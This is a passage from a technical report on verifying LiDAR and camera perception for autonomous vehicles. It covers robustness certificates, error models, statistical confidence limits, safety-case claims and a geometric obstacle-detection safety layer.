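Miao and colleagues use an inverse contract while the car is moving. From each report, their method infers a set of states that could have produced it, selects the most dangerous one, and has the controller act as if it were true. If the camera estimates that the car ahead is 20 m away and the set runs from 17 to 22 m, the controller acts on 17 m.

Miao and colleagues tested this correction in the CARLA simulator on a car that has to keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead. They ran 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 ended safely with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather did when two common neural networks detected the cars and lanes. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average. In the remaining 12, the true state was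 outside the inferred set at some point, so conformance had failed. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

The choice of controller made a large difference. In bad weather, the correction rescued all 15 scenarios with one controller but only six of 15 with another, although the detectors and the correction were the same. A conformance rate of 91.2% therefore can't be judged good or bad without specifying the controller.

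The method can't do much for a pedestrian the detector misses. An empty list of detections could come from any scene in which the detector misses someone. If the detector can miss a person at any distance, the most dangerous scene consistent with an empty list always has a person right in front of the car, and a car that acted on that scene would never move.

### Where a certificate enters

None of these studies uses robustness certificates, but a certificate can fill a definite place in both methods. Let $\hat d(x)$ be the distance the detector estimates from the recorded point cloud *x*, and let *x′* be any changed version in the perturbation set *S(x)*. Then

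$$|\hat d(x')-d|\ \le\ \underbrace{|\hat d(x)-d|}_{\text{measured on the recording}}+\underbrace{|\hat d(x')-\hat d(x)|}_{\text{bounded by the certificate}}.$$

At 25 m, the braking contract allows an error of 1.25 m. If the distance estimated from the recorded frame is 0.9 m too long, and a certificate shows that moving each point by up to 2 cm changes the estimate by at most 0.3 m, the total error is at most 1.2 m and the frame satisfies the contract for the whole perturbation set. If the recorded error is 1.4 m, the frame violates the contract before any point is moved, so no certificate can show that it complies. COMMIT computes limits on the position of a box's centre, which are the kind needed to bound the change in the estimate.

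The sum still applies only to a recorded frame. To get a limit for future encounters, the company could add the two terms in every frame, take the largest sum in each encounter and apply conformal prediction to those values. The limit would hold for a new encounter of the same kind even if its points moved anywhere within *S(x)*. The recordings already contain ordinary sensor noise, so a set meant to represent that noise counts some of it twice, which makes the limit cautious but does not harm safety.

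The loop complicates this step because a change in the point cloud can make the car brake later, and the following frames will differ from any in the recordings. In the braking example, the company can avoid the problem by recording approaches at a steady 50 km/h down to 23 m, since the estimates don't affect the car until it brakes. The company would need a separate argument for a car that adjusts its speed continuously.

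The company can include certificates in the error model by fitting a stricter Markov chain, which counts a frame as a detection only if the detector found the pedestrian and the certificate held. Every other frame counts as a miss. Running the simulation with both this chain and the ordinary one shows how much the perturbation set could affect the vehicle's collision rate. If the rate hardly changes, a tighter proof isn't worth the effort. Any flaws in the recordings still affect the stricter chain.

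### How an error model misleads

To validate an error model, Piazzoni and colleagues require that the car behave the same with the model as with its real sensors and detector. If the model was fitted to real recordings, checking this requires physical tests. For instance, engineers could have a dummy step out on a test track and compare when the real car and the simulated one begin to brake. Checking that the model reproduces the size and distribution of the real errors is easier, but they call it arguably less effective.

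Such a check can pass while the model is badly wrong about long gaps. Suppose again that 1% of pedestrians wear coats that make the detector miss them in every frame, and that it misses everyone else 5% of the time, independently. A Markov chain fitted to all pedestrians together reproduces the overall miss rate of 6% and the probability that one miss follows another. But it predicts ten misses in a row from the first frame in about one encounter in 21 million, when the real figure is one in 100. Adding cells for distance and visibility doesn't help, because the coat causes the long gaps. The company has to compare the longest gap in each real encounter with the longest gaps the model produces.

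Time steps are another source of error. The annotations in nuScenes are half a second apart, so the misses in the example chain above, which last 2.5 steps, last 1.25 s. If an engineer applies the same probabilities at every LiDAR sweep, misses last only 0.25 s and the simulated car looks much safer than it is. The annotations also can't show whether the detector lost the pedestrian between them, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m in that half second.

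The model produces numbers even for conditions missing from its data, but those numbers aren't evidence of how perception would perform there. The smoothing by Piazzoni and colleagues fills an empty cell with the average of its neighbours, so a simulation can run through places where nobody measured an error. Their model also has no parameter for weather and doesn't generate false detections, so it can't show a car braking for a pedestrian who isn't there. A company can at least record which cells each simulated encounter passes through and how many real examples each cell contains, and treat a safe result that depends on empty cells as untested.

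## What certified frames allow one to conclude about the vehicle

Say a company has recorded pedestrians between 31 and 38 m away and obtained certificates for nearly all of them. To reach a claim about the vehicle, its engineers have to argue from each of these statements to the next:

1. In this recorded frame, the detector finds the pedestrian under every change in the perturbation set *S(x)*.
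2. The same is true of nearly all pedestrians in this distance band, on the roads where the company recorded.
3. The frames that the car meets in use resemble the recorded ones.
4. The car gets through nearly every encounter without a collision.
5. The vehicle is acceptably safe in its operational design domain.

A certificate proves only a statement about a single frame. A claim about a whole distance band also requires sampling frames, and extending that claim from the recordings to real use requires knowledge of the roads where the vehicle will drive. The outcome of an encounter with a pedestrian also depends on the tracker, the planner and the brakes, and the safety of the vehicle includes hazards that do not involve pedestrians.

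### A lower limit on recall

The best argument for certificates is a theorem. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove that a classifier's certified accuracy is a lower limit on its accuracy after any permitted change to its inputs. The same reasoning works for a detector if the property *φ* includes the true box. Let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution that the recorded frames come from, and $\mathcal D'$ any distribution that results when noise or an attacker changes each frame within *S(x)*. Then

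$$R_{\text{cert}}(\mathcal D)\le R(\mathcal D').$$

A pedestrian counts towards certified recall only if the detector finds that person under every change in the set, including the one that actually occurs. So if certified recall is 0.75, an attacker who knows the network and picks the worst change in the set for each frame still can't push recall below 0.75. The company can rely on this limit without knowing how likely each change is. Testing can't provide such a limit, because a better search might still find a harmful change that earlier searches missed.

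The theorem assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout *S(x)*, and that inputs with different right answers lie far enough apart. This is reasonable for a person nearby, since moving the points by 2 cm doesn't make a person look like a bush. But at 80 m, a person returns about five points, and a signpost might return nearly the same five, in which case no detector could be right about both.

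Critics say small perturbation sets are too narrow, because real attackers don't limit themselves to small changes, and too generous to attackers, because few control every part of the input. Mangal and colleagues reply that resisting small changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and point to evidence that it can also help against other kinds of change. That is a fair reason to want certificates, but a detector that meets this requirement can still fail in heavy rain.

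Ordinary recall would be enough if the recordings matched real use perfectly. Certified recall protects against small differences between the recordings and real use, such as those caused by a new batch of sensors that measures every distance 1 cm too long, provided that *S(x)* lets all the affected points move.

### Three thousand frames from sixty encounters

The theorem is about the whole distribution $\mathcal D$, but a company has only a sample from it. Suppose it tests *n* independent frames and every one receives a certificate. If a share *u* of all such frames would fail to get one, this result has probability $(1-u)^n$. The 95% upper limit on *u* is therefore

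$$u\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 3,000 frames, the limit is 0.1%. Mangal and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as one way to make this step, which is valid but gives a limit of 2.2% here because it doesn't take into account that there were no failures.

Now suppose the 3,000 frames come from 60 encounters of 50 frames each. Frames from one encounter show the same person in the same coat on the same street, so it is more cautious to count encounters. With *n* = 60, the limit on the share of encounters with at least one uncertified frame is 4.9%, about fifty times higher than before. If encounters are equally long, this limit also holds for the share of uncertified frames.

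Between these extremes, a standard approximation divides the number of frames by 1 + 49*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between frames of the same encounter.

| Correlation *ρ* | Equivalent number of independent frames | Upper limit on the uncertified share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 508 | 0.59% |
| 0.5 | 118 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

The company can't estimate *ρ* for failures from recordings that contain no failure, so it has little basis for choosing one of the middle rows. To support 0.1% without assuming anything about *ρ*, it needs about 3,000 separate encounters, and adding frames to the same 60 encounters doesn't help.

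A perfect result is also unlikely. In the earlier example, the tool certified 150 of 200 pedestrians. If these cases were independent, the company could claim with 95% confidence that certified recall is at least about 0.69, well below the 0.90 minimum for ordinary recall in that distance band.

### Errors in the certificates themselves

A probabilistic method may wrongly certify a fragile frame with probability up to *α*. The simplest correction, adding *α* to the limit, is more cautious than necessary, since it raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.2% when *α* = 0.001. If a share *w* of frames is fragile, at least *w*(1 − *α*) of all frames should go uncertified on average, so the limit on *w* is 0.1%/(1 − 0.001), which is still 0.1% after rounding. With *α* = 0.05 it rises to 0.105%, as long as the errors in different frames are independent.

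A single bug in the certification software can invalidate all 3,000 certificates at once, so their errors aren't independent. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier certifiers could certify outputs that weren't robust, in ways an attacker could exploit. Some relied on approximations that don't guarantee a correct bound. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a program against its specification. Certifying more frames with the same software doesn't reduce the risk of a bug. If an assessor puts the chance of a serious bug at 1%, confidence in the 0.1% limit falls from 95% to about 94%.

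### Weighting failures by how often they occur

A test set may contain far more or far fewer night scenes than the car will meet. Reliability engineers correct for this with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines such a profile with evidence of robustness. It builds on a shorter version, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021).

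The method has four steps. Engineers first divide the input space into small cells, each small enough that all its inputs should have the same right answer. They then estimate the probability $\mathrm{Op}_i$ that an input in real use falls into cell *i*, by smoothing the distribution of recorded inputs. Next, they estimate the probability $\lambda_i$ that the network gives a wrong answer within that cell. Finally, they add up the products:

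$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

The result *λ* is the probability that the network gets the next input wrong. The example below shows the arithmetic with three large cells, although real cells are tiny. Its figures are invented and describe pedestrians between 31 and 38 m away.

| Cell | Probability in use | Failure rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full view, light clothing | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
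| In full view, dark clothing | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| Partly hidden | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.0040 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0065 |

The detector misses 0.65% of pedestrians, and more than half of those misses come from a cell that makes up only 2% of cases. If the share of dark clothing rises from 8% to 28% in winter and light clothing falls to 70%, the miss rate rises to 1.03% with the same detector. A test set with equal numbers from each cell would give 7.4%, which is not the miss rate in any season.

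In a related approach, *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks (2024)* uses a program to generate random inputs, estimates the risk that the network's answer changes near each one, and combines these risks into a curve for the whole distribution. The curve is only as realistic as the inputs the program generates.

### From two dimensions to 84

Dong and colleagues first apply their method to points in a square, a test problem set by the railway company Siemens Mobility. They divide the square into 62,500 cells and estimate that the classifier gets 0.489% of inputs wrong, with a 97.5% upper limit of 0.490%. (The column of variances in their results must contain standard deviations, because the upper limits follow only on that reading.)

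That limit is suspiciously tight, since the classifier's ordinary test error was 1.8%, almost four times as high. If the data represent real use, as the method assumes, both figures estimate the same thing. One likely reason for the gap is that the method gives each cell without data the label that the classifier predicts most often there, so an area where the classifier is consistently wrong appears almost free of errors. The limit is also tight because the calculation treats the errors in 62,500 estimates as independent, which lets them largely cancel out.

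Formal proofs can put an upper limit on a cell's failure rate. If a proof covers only part of a cell, engineers can count the rest as failures. In a square cell, a certified region 90% as wide as the cell in each direction covers 81% of the area, so the failure rate is at most 19%. This limit becomes too weak to be useful when inputs have many dimensions. A pedestrian who returns 28 points has 84 coordinates, so a certified region with the same relative width covers only $0.9^{84}$, or 0.014%, of the cell's volume, and the limit on the failure rate rises to 99.99%.

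For the same reason, certified regions around recorded frames contain almost none of the frames the car will encounter. Suppose the LiDAR scans a motionless person twice, and each distance measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The chance that all 28 points in the second sweep lie within 2 cm of those in the first is about one in 90 million. Although a certificate covers infinitely many inputs, a new frame of the same person will almost never be among them. Engineers therefore can't cover the input space by adding up certified regions, and have to treat each certificate as one passed test in a sample, subject to the sampling limits above.

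### An underwater vehicle and a ground robot

For images, Dong and colleagues can't examine every cell either. They use a neural network to compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile in that smaller space, and examine a random sample of cells. In their main case study, a simulated underwater vehicle uses a YOLOv3 detector to recognise objects such as pipes and oil barrels. They compress each image from 196,608 values to eight, and estimate the failure rate inside each sampled cell by random sampling instead of proof. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately altered examples, lowered the estimated misclassification rate.

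A second case study used a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such training can make a system less reliable overall. A company that trains a detector to obtain more certificates should therefore check whether ordinary recall falls.

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions openly, and several are hard to defend for pedestrians in traffic.

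| Assumption | How it could fail for LiDAR pedestrian detection |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different right answers are separated by a gap that the data reveal | At long range, a person and a post may return almost the same points |
| The recordings represent real use | The company recorded in summer and the car also drives in November |
| The network is better than guessing in every cell | It may miss people in one kind of coat every time |
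| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | A calibration error shifts all the points in the same direction |
| Estimates for different cells are independent | One weakness with dark clothing raises the failure rate in many cells at once |
| In the version for images, sampling of cells is the main uncertainty | The estimated profile may be wrong by more than the sampling error |

The method covers only classification so far. In the underwater study, Dong and colleagues removed images with several kinds of object, but a city street nearly always contains several kinds. They leave object location, the timing of detections and tracking to future work, and these matter most for someone who has just stepped into the road. The method also treats successive inputs as independent, although misses within an encounter are correlated.

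For the whole vehicle, they draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident. In one branch, a misclassified object leads to bad navigation and then to the loss of a safe distance. They suggest setting the acceptable accident rate by comparing the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but note that statistics on how divers and operators perform may be lacking.

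### Combining proofs with experience

In an earlier paper from the same group, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) judge findings about robustness on single inputs to be "insufficient by themselves" for claims about a system's safety. They use verification results as a starting belief and update it with failure-free operation. The assessor only has to state a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is at most *ε*, which leaves room for doubt about the verification tool and the labels. The calculation then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that belief.

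Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate per encounter is at most 1 in 10,000, and the car then completes 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 with probability 0.9, and otherwise just above the limit the company wants to claim. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the confidence becomes

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^{3000}}{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^{3000}+0.1\,(1-0.001)^{3000}}\approx 0.993.$$

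Confidence in the weaker claim thus rises to 99.3%. Confidence in the original claim of 1 in 10,000 stays at 90%, because the true rate might be only slightly higher than claimed, and 3,000 encounters are too few to detect the difference. The company also has to justify the initial 90%. Verified regions can support it in a one-dimensional example like the paper's, but in 84 dimensions they cover too little, so the company would have to rely on sampled recall and expert judgement.

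### Statistical guarantees instead of proofs

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) take a stricter position in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, writing that "existing works cannot actually achieve provable guarantees" for these systems. Three of them also worked on the cell method. They argue that exact proofs don't scale to modern networks, that the environment is too uncertain to guarantee no failures, and that failures are too easy to find in neural networks to hope for a perfect network.

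The objection about size is weaker than it looks, because median smoothing, the technique behind COMMIT, already works on large networks. The objection about the environment is much stronger, because no proof about point clouds can establish which ones a vehicle will encounter on the street.

Bensalem and colleagues propose to settle for statements of the form

$$P(\text{error}\le\varepsilon)>1-\delta,$$

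first for the whole system and then for its learned components. They also want a monitor to run beside the network. It groups past decisions by similarity and encloses each group in a box, in the space of the network's internal features. If a new input falls into a box of correct decisions, the monitor accepts the output, and if it falls into a box of wrong ones, it rejects it. With 200 independent decisions in a box and no error among them, the 95% limit on the error rate there is 1.5%.

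A second estimate covers how often the monitor can confidently place a new input. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two estimates to future work, so they haven't yet delivered the guarantee they propose. Like certified recall, that guarantee would depend on representative data. Its advantage is that it concerns the error rate in use, which the safety case needs.

A single average error rate for the detector is enough only if perception fails independently of everything else. If its failures are correlated with other conditions, the average can be misleading, and the analysis has to use individual inputs. For example, suppose roads are wet 10% of the time, and the detector finds a pedestrian too late in 1% of wet encounters and 0.1% of dry ones. Suppose also that the brakes can make up for a late detection on dry roads but not on wet ones. Multiplying the average late-detection rate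 by the chance of a wet road gives 0.0019 × 0.1, or 1.9 crashes in 10,000 encounters. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.01, or 10 in 10,000.

### Missing labels, darkness and unknown situations

Labels are a practical obstacle to all these methods. A fleet can record millions of frames, but nobody knows for certain who was in them until people have annotated them. A company can reduce the work by annotating a random sample. It can also use software to find some of the people the detector missed. A person missed at 35 m may be obvious at 15 m, and the software can trace that person's track back to the earlier frames. This doesn't recover people the detector never finds, so the company also needs another type of sensor or human annotators who look at the raw data.

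Many realistic changes, such as the onset of dusk, are far larger than any usual perturbation set, so a certificate for tiny changes to a bright image does not cover them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception (2025)* reports results for TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. For the four combinations of position and heading that the paper lists, the network was right in 91% of bright images and 39% of dark ones.

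One answer is to define *S(x)* by a physical quantity, as with haze in the traffic-sign example. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers already do this for rotations, by limiting the angle instead of the change in each pixel. But they concede that nobody can formally specify everything that would look the same to a person. A company can write down a formula for rotation, but it has to measure how a wet black coat affects LiDAR echoes.

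Unknown situations are harder still, because a profile built from recordings gives them little or no weight. If analysts sort 3,000 encounters by type and find 30 types that occur only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is about 30/3,000, or 1%. If the company assumes that the detector always fails in such cases, this adds 0.01 to the failure rate, more than the 0.0065 from all three cells in the table above. That assumption may be too pessimistic, but certificates for the known types don't justify a lower figure.

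### Certificates computed while driving

A car could also compute a certificate for each sweep and slow down whenever the tool can't provide one. Mangal and colleagues prove that if the received input is certified, and an attacker changed the original by no more than the certified amount, the network gives the same answer as it would have given for the original. A failed check proves nothing, and an attacker can provoke failures to slow the car down.

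*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models this kind of safeguard for TaxiNet. When a check fails, the system reads the camera again, and after a set number of consecutive failures it stops or enters a safe mode. The paper lists robustness checks as one option but uses rules extracted from the network, because the available robustness tools didn't suit TaxiNet. Of 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the rule-based check.

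At that rate, a car needs to wait for several failures in a row before it reacts. If 17.9% of sweeps fail independently and the car slows down after three consecutive failures, it does so about every 21 seconds. Requiring six consecutive failures reduces this to about once an hour, but six sweeps take 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 8 m. In practice, however, failures will cluster in difficult scenes. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that their images are independent samples from a distribution that doesn't change.

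Speed is another obstacle. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) estimate in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that a smoothing certificate takes about 2,000 runs of the network per input. At 20 ms per run on one processor, that's 40 seconds for a single sweep. They replace most of this computation with a faster check and set its strictness using a sample of unlabelled inputs.

| Method, tested on ImageNet photographs | Runs per input | Inputs certified |
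|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 2,000 | 70% |
| Cheap check alone | 51 | 56% |
| Cheap check, with the full certificate when it fails | 829 | 72% |

The check needs only one of the 51 runs, and the other 50 produce the smoothed prediction, but all 51 together take a second, ten times the interval between sweeps. This one-run check also gives a weaker guarantee. On average over future inputs, it approves a changed answer at most 5% of the time, but, like the limits from conformal prediction, this guarantee may fail for a particular group, such as people in dark coats. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too slow for use while driving and prefer networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change, because these need hardly any extra computation.

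A passed check shows only that the output is "stable", not that it is "correct", in the words of *Lipschitz Thinking (2026)*. If a person in a dark coat returns so few points that no box comes near the confidence threshold, the list of detections stays empty under every 2 cm shift, so the check passes and the car keeps its speed. The check is better at catching borderline cases, such as a pedestrian box with a confidence of 0.51.

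A failed check could still be a useful warning sign. Păsăreanu and colleagues expect networks to be more accurate on inputs that pass such checks, and Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that this holds for robustness checks. A company can measure the effect on annotated recordings. Suppose the detector misses 80 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the check fails for 30 of those 80 and for 100 of the 920 the detector finds. The miss rate is then 23% when the check fails and 5.7% when it passes. Slowing down after a failed check would help with the 30 missed pedestrians it flags but would not protect the other 50.

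### Claims that certificates can support

| Claim | Support from certificates | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| With this software, the detector finds the pedestrian in this recorded frame under every change in *S(x)* | Sufficient, if the tool is sound and the annotation is right | None |
| In this test set, recall stays at or above 0.75 under every change in *S(x)* | Sufficient, on the same conditions | None |
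| Recall in this distance band stays above a stated limit on the company's roads | Partial | A random sample of independent encounters and an up-to-date operational profile |
| An attacker with known equipment can't hide a pedestrian | Partial | A threat analysis showing that *S(x)* contains everything the equipment can do |
| The car stops for pedestrians who step out | Partial, and small | Recordings of whole encounters, and a simulation or a perception contract that covers the tracker, planner and brakes |
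| The detector finds people in clothing, weather or situations missing from the recordings | None | New recordings and tests |
| An empty list of detections in live traffic means that the road is clear | None | A second type of sensor, and a speed that allows for missed people |
| The vehicle is at least as safe as a careful human driver | None directly | The rest of the safety case |

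## Assembling and reviewing the perception argument

Suppose the company writes out its argument for the pedestrian who steps out 40 m ahead. It wants to claim that, at up to 50 km/h, LiDAR misses cause the car to hit a visible pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours. "Visible" means that the LiDAR has a clear view of the person from the moment they step out. A separate claim about how fast the car may pass parked vehicles covers anyone who stays hidden until the last few metres.

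### One claim written out in full

| Item | Statement | Evidence, and who supplies it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | At up to 50 km/h, in clear air on dry and wet roads, LiDAR misses cause a collision with a visible pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours | The items below; the safety-case team | Claim 2, 3, 4 or 6 fails, or an assumption is false |
| Assumption A | The LiDAR is clean, working and calibrated, and nobody is interfering with it | Fault and threat analyses; the hardware and security teams | A fault or attack that the car doesn't notice |
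| Assumption B | A pedestrian steps out near the limit of the stopping distance at most once in 1,000 hours | Fleet recordings; the field-data team | A higher rate in any city or season |
| Claim 2 | If the tracker confirms a pedestrian 31 m ahead on a wet road, or 23 m on a dry one, the car stops in time | Track tests with a dummy; the planning and braking teams | The car touches the dummy |
| Claim 3 | The tracker confirms the pedestrian too late, or loses the track, in at most 1 of 10,000 such encounters | Whole recorded encounters, replayed through the detector and tracker; an independent test team | Any failure in 30,000 encounters |
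| Claim 4 | Recall is at least 0.98 from 23 to 38 m and 0.99 below 23 m | Annotated frames, with separate results for children, dark clothing and partly hidden people; the same test team | A 95% lower limit, counted by encounter, below the minimum in any band or group |
| Claim 5 | Sensor noise and small displacements of the points on a pedestrian don't prevent confirmation | Certificates for the first five frames of each recorded encounter; the verification team, with noise figures from the LiDAR's manufacturer | Fewer than three certified frames in an encounter |
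| Claim 6 | The car runs the software that the teams tested and certified | Checksums of the weights, preprocessing and number format; the release manager | Any mismatch |

Claim 3 allows one failure per 10,000 encounters, the same rate as the earlier collision target. With a recall of 0.98 and independent misses, the tracker fails to confirm the pedestrian an average of 0.78 times per 10,000 encounters. That leaves 0.22 failures per 10,000 for tracks it loses while the car brakes, so there is little room for misses that come in runs.

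Claim 3 is the most expensive to test. At one risky encounter per 1,000 hours, collecting 30,000 would take 30 million hours of driving. The test team has to use ordinary pedestrians instead, restarting the tracker when each one is 38 m away, and argue that people who step out look the same in the LiDAR data.

The certificates appear only under claim 5, and claim 1 can hold without them. They mainly help if a replacement LiDAR measures slightly differently from the ones that made the recordings. If an encounter fails, the company can record more pedestrians with sensors at the edge of the manufacturing tolerance. It should expect many failures, because at the earlier example's certified recall of 0.75, about one encounter in ten would have fewer than three certified frames. Median smoothing also can't certify a shift of the whole sweep, so claim 5 lets only the pedestrian's own points move,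 and tests have to cover the rest of the scene.

The first version of such a table will probably need revision. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, start from a requirement that a robot arm is unlikely to hit a worker forcefully. They find it hard to turn this into requirements for the detector, and recommend starting with an incomplete set and repeating the cycle until the evidence is sufficient. For claim 4, Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, add a useful test: good new test data should at first lower the measured performance, because it includes cases that the detector handles badly. If recall doesn't fall when the test team adds pedestrians meant to be hard to detect, the detector probably doesn't find them hard.

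### What a reviewer should look for

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. A reviewer can find signs of most of the defeaters below without running any software.

| Defeater | How it shows in the documents | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation set doesn't match the sensor | The certificate allows shifts of 2 cm, but the data sheet gives an accuracy of 5 cm; nothing states whether points may disappear | A set derived from measured errors of the exact sensor model |
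| The certified model isn't the deployed one | The certificate names an exported or smoothed network, and the release notes name another | Matching checksums, and a sample of frames rerun on the car's computer |
| An average hides a weak distance band | One recall or mAP figure covers everything "up to 80 m" | Results for each band, with the number of people in it |
| The frames come from few encounters | The report counts thousands of frames but no people, streets or days | Confidence limits calculated from the number of encounters |
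| The argument leaves out the tracker | A claim about braking follows directly from recall per frame | Replayed encounters, with the longest gap in each |
| The company retrained without new certificates | The certificates carry an older version number than the release | New certificates for the new weights |
| The property *φ* allows a useless answer | The text calls the output "stable" and never mentions the true box | A property that includes the pedestrian's annotated position |
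| Someone relaxed a limit after the test | The requirement and the test report give different numbers, as with SMIRK's 1% and 3% | A dated reason for the change, from someone outside the test team |

The reviewer also needs some independence from the work. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes its approach in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). Safety specialists who didn't develop the test methods write the safety case, the owners of the methods check that it describes them correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

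### After retraining

A certificate is no longer valid once the company changes the detector's weights, because the old and new detectors may agree on every test frame and still behave differently somewhere inside *S(x)*. Retraining also invalidates the evidence for claims 3 and 4, but the braking tests and the exposure figure remain valid if nothing else has changed.

Recertification takes a manageable amount of computing. Running five frames from each of 30,000 encounters, with 1,000 noisy copies per frame and 20 ms per run, takes 35 days on one processor or one day on 35 processors. The test team should compare the results pedestrian by pedestrian, because the old and new detectors could each be certified for 150 of 200 pedestrians even if the new one is no longer certified for 12 of the original 150 and is certified for 12 others instead. After many releases, developers will also have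 tuned the detector to the test encounters, so the test team should keep some encounters in reserve and replace them regularly.

Published release procedures would accommodate such a rule. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, Peña (2026) said that Waymo issues no software update without a review that ends with its safety board. The *Driverless Safety Report 2025* from the driverless-truck developer Aurora (2025) describes version control for software, sensor firmware and vehicle hardware, which claim 6 requires.

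### A simpler check beside the detector

A company can add a small program that looks for obstacles in the same point cloud as the large network, and prove when that program works instead of proving properties of the network. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives such a proof for Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that uses only geometry to separate obstacles from the ground. The algorithm doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a bin, because the car has to avoid both.

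In each direction, the algorithm goes through the LiDAR's points from the lowest beam upwards and calculates the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is near 0°. When the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10°, the algorithm assigns that point and all those above it to an obstacle.

The main proof is short. Suppose two beams hit an upright obstacle, and the line from the last ground point to the first obstacle point has slope *α*. The line between the two obstacle points is vertical, so the slope changes by *α* and then by 90° − *α*. At least one of these changes exceeds the threshold:

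$$\max(\alpha,\;90^\circ-\alpha)\ \ge\ 45^\circ\ >\ 10^\circ.$$

If only one beam hits the obstacle, *α* itself must exceed 10°. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to sloping surfaces, raised obstacles, hills and range noise.

Unlike a certificate, the main result holds for every point cloud that meets three conditions. Every beam that hits something solid must return a measurable echo, the obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, and at least one beam must reach the ground in front of it. For the main LiDAR in Waymo's public dataset, the smallest detectable height stays below 0.5 m out to 75 m. A child 1.1 m tall is well above that height, but someone lying in the road may be below it.

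On 16 clear-weather scenes from that dataset, 7,565 annotated obstacles met the ground condition and posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 163 of them as missed. Bansal and colleagues inspected each case and attributed 153 to inaccurate annotations. The other ten were one vehicle in consecutive frames, which the algorithm had found but split into two boxes. That left no misses, but a reviewer should have somebody else repeat the inspection. Even with no misses in 16 scenes, the true share of scenes with a miss could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. The results also don't separate pedestrians from vehicles.

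### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) runs this algorithm as a safety layer beside Apollo, the driving system from the error-model study. The layer compares the obstacles it detects with those Apollo detects. If Apollo has missed one that the car could hit within the time the car needs to stop, the layer applies the brakes.

Their guarantee for stationary obstacles is the stopping-distance formula solved for speed. With guaranteed detection range *R*, safety margin *m*, deceleration *a* and computing delay *L*, the car can always stop if its speed is below

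$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{(aL)^2+2a(R-m)}-aL.$$

With *a* = 7.5 m/s² and *L* = 0.01 s, the calculated speed for an obstacle 0.75 m high is 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a detection range of about 21 m.

They tested the design in 2,400 simulated runs, with a vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead and starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's output. In those runs, the car with the safety layer did as well as a car that braked fully from the start at speeds below the limit, but collided more often above it.

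The delay of 0.01 s is too short, because in the paper's own measurements the safety layer took up to 38 ms to detect obstacles and up to 10 ms for the remaining steps. Correcting this lowers the allowed speed by only about 1 km/h, but the brakes also need time to respond. With the 0.5 s delay and 6 m/s² braking assumed for the city street, a range of 21 m allows about 47 km/h on a dry road. On a wet road, with 4 m/s² braking, it allows about 40 km/h.

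Pedestrians are taller than 0.75 m, which helps, but they are narrow. The simulated LiDAR's beams are 1° apart horizontally, so beyond 29 m a person 50 cm wide could stand between two of them. The LiDAR in Waymo's dataset has beams 0.136° apart, so the gap at 38 m is only 9 cm.

For the fragment above, the simple check does something that no certificate can do, because it may find a person whom the detector misses in every frame. It would be most useful for someone standing in the road in a posture or costume missing from the training data. But it has several weaknesses:

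- The guarantee covers stationary obstacles, and the pedestrian in the example is walking.
- Both programs use the same LiDAR. A coat that absorbs the laser pulses violates the condition about echoes, so the company can't multiply the two miss rates as if they were independent.
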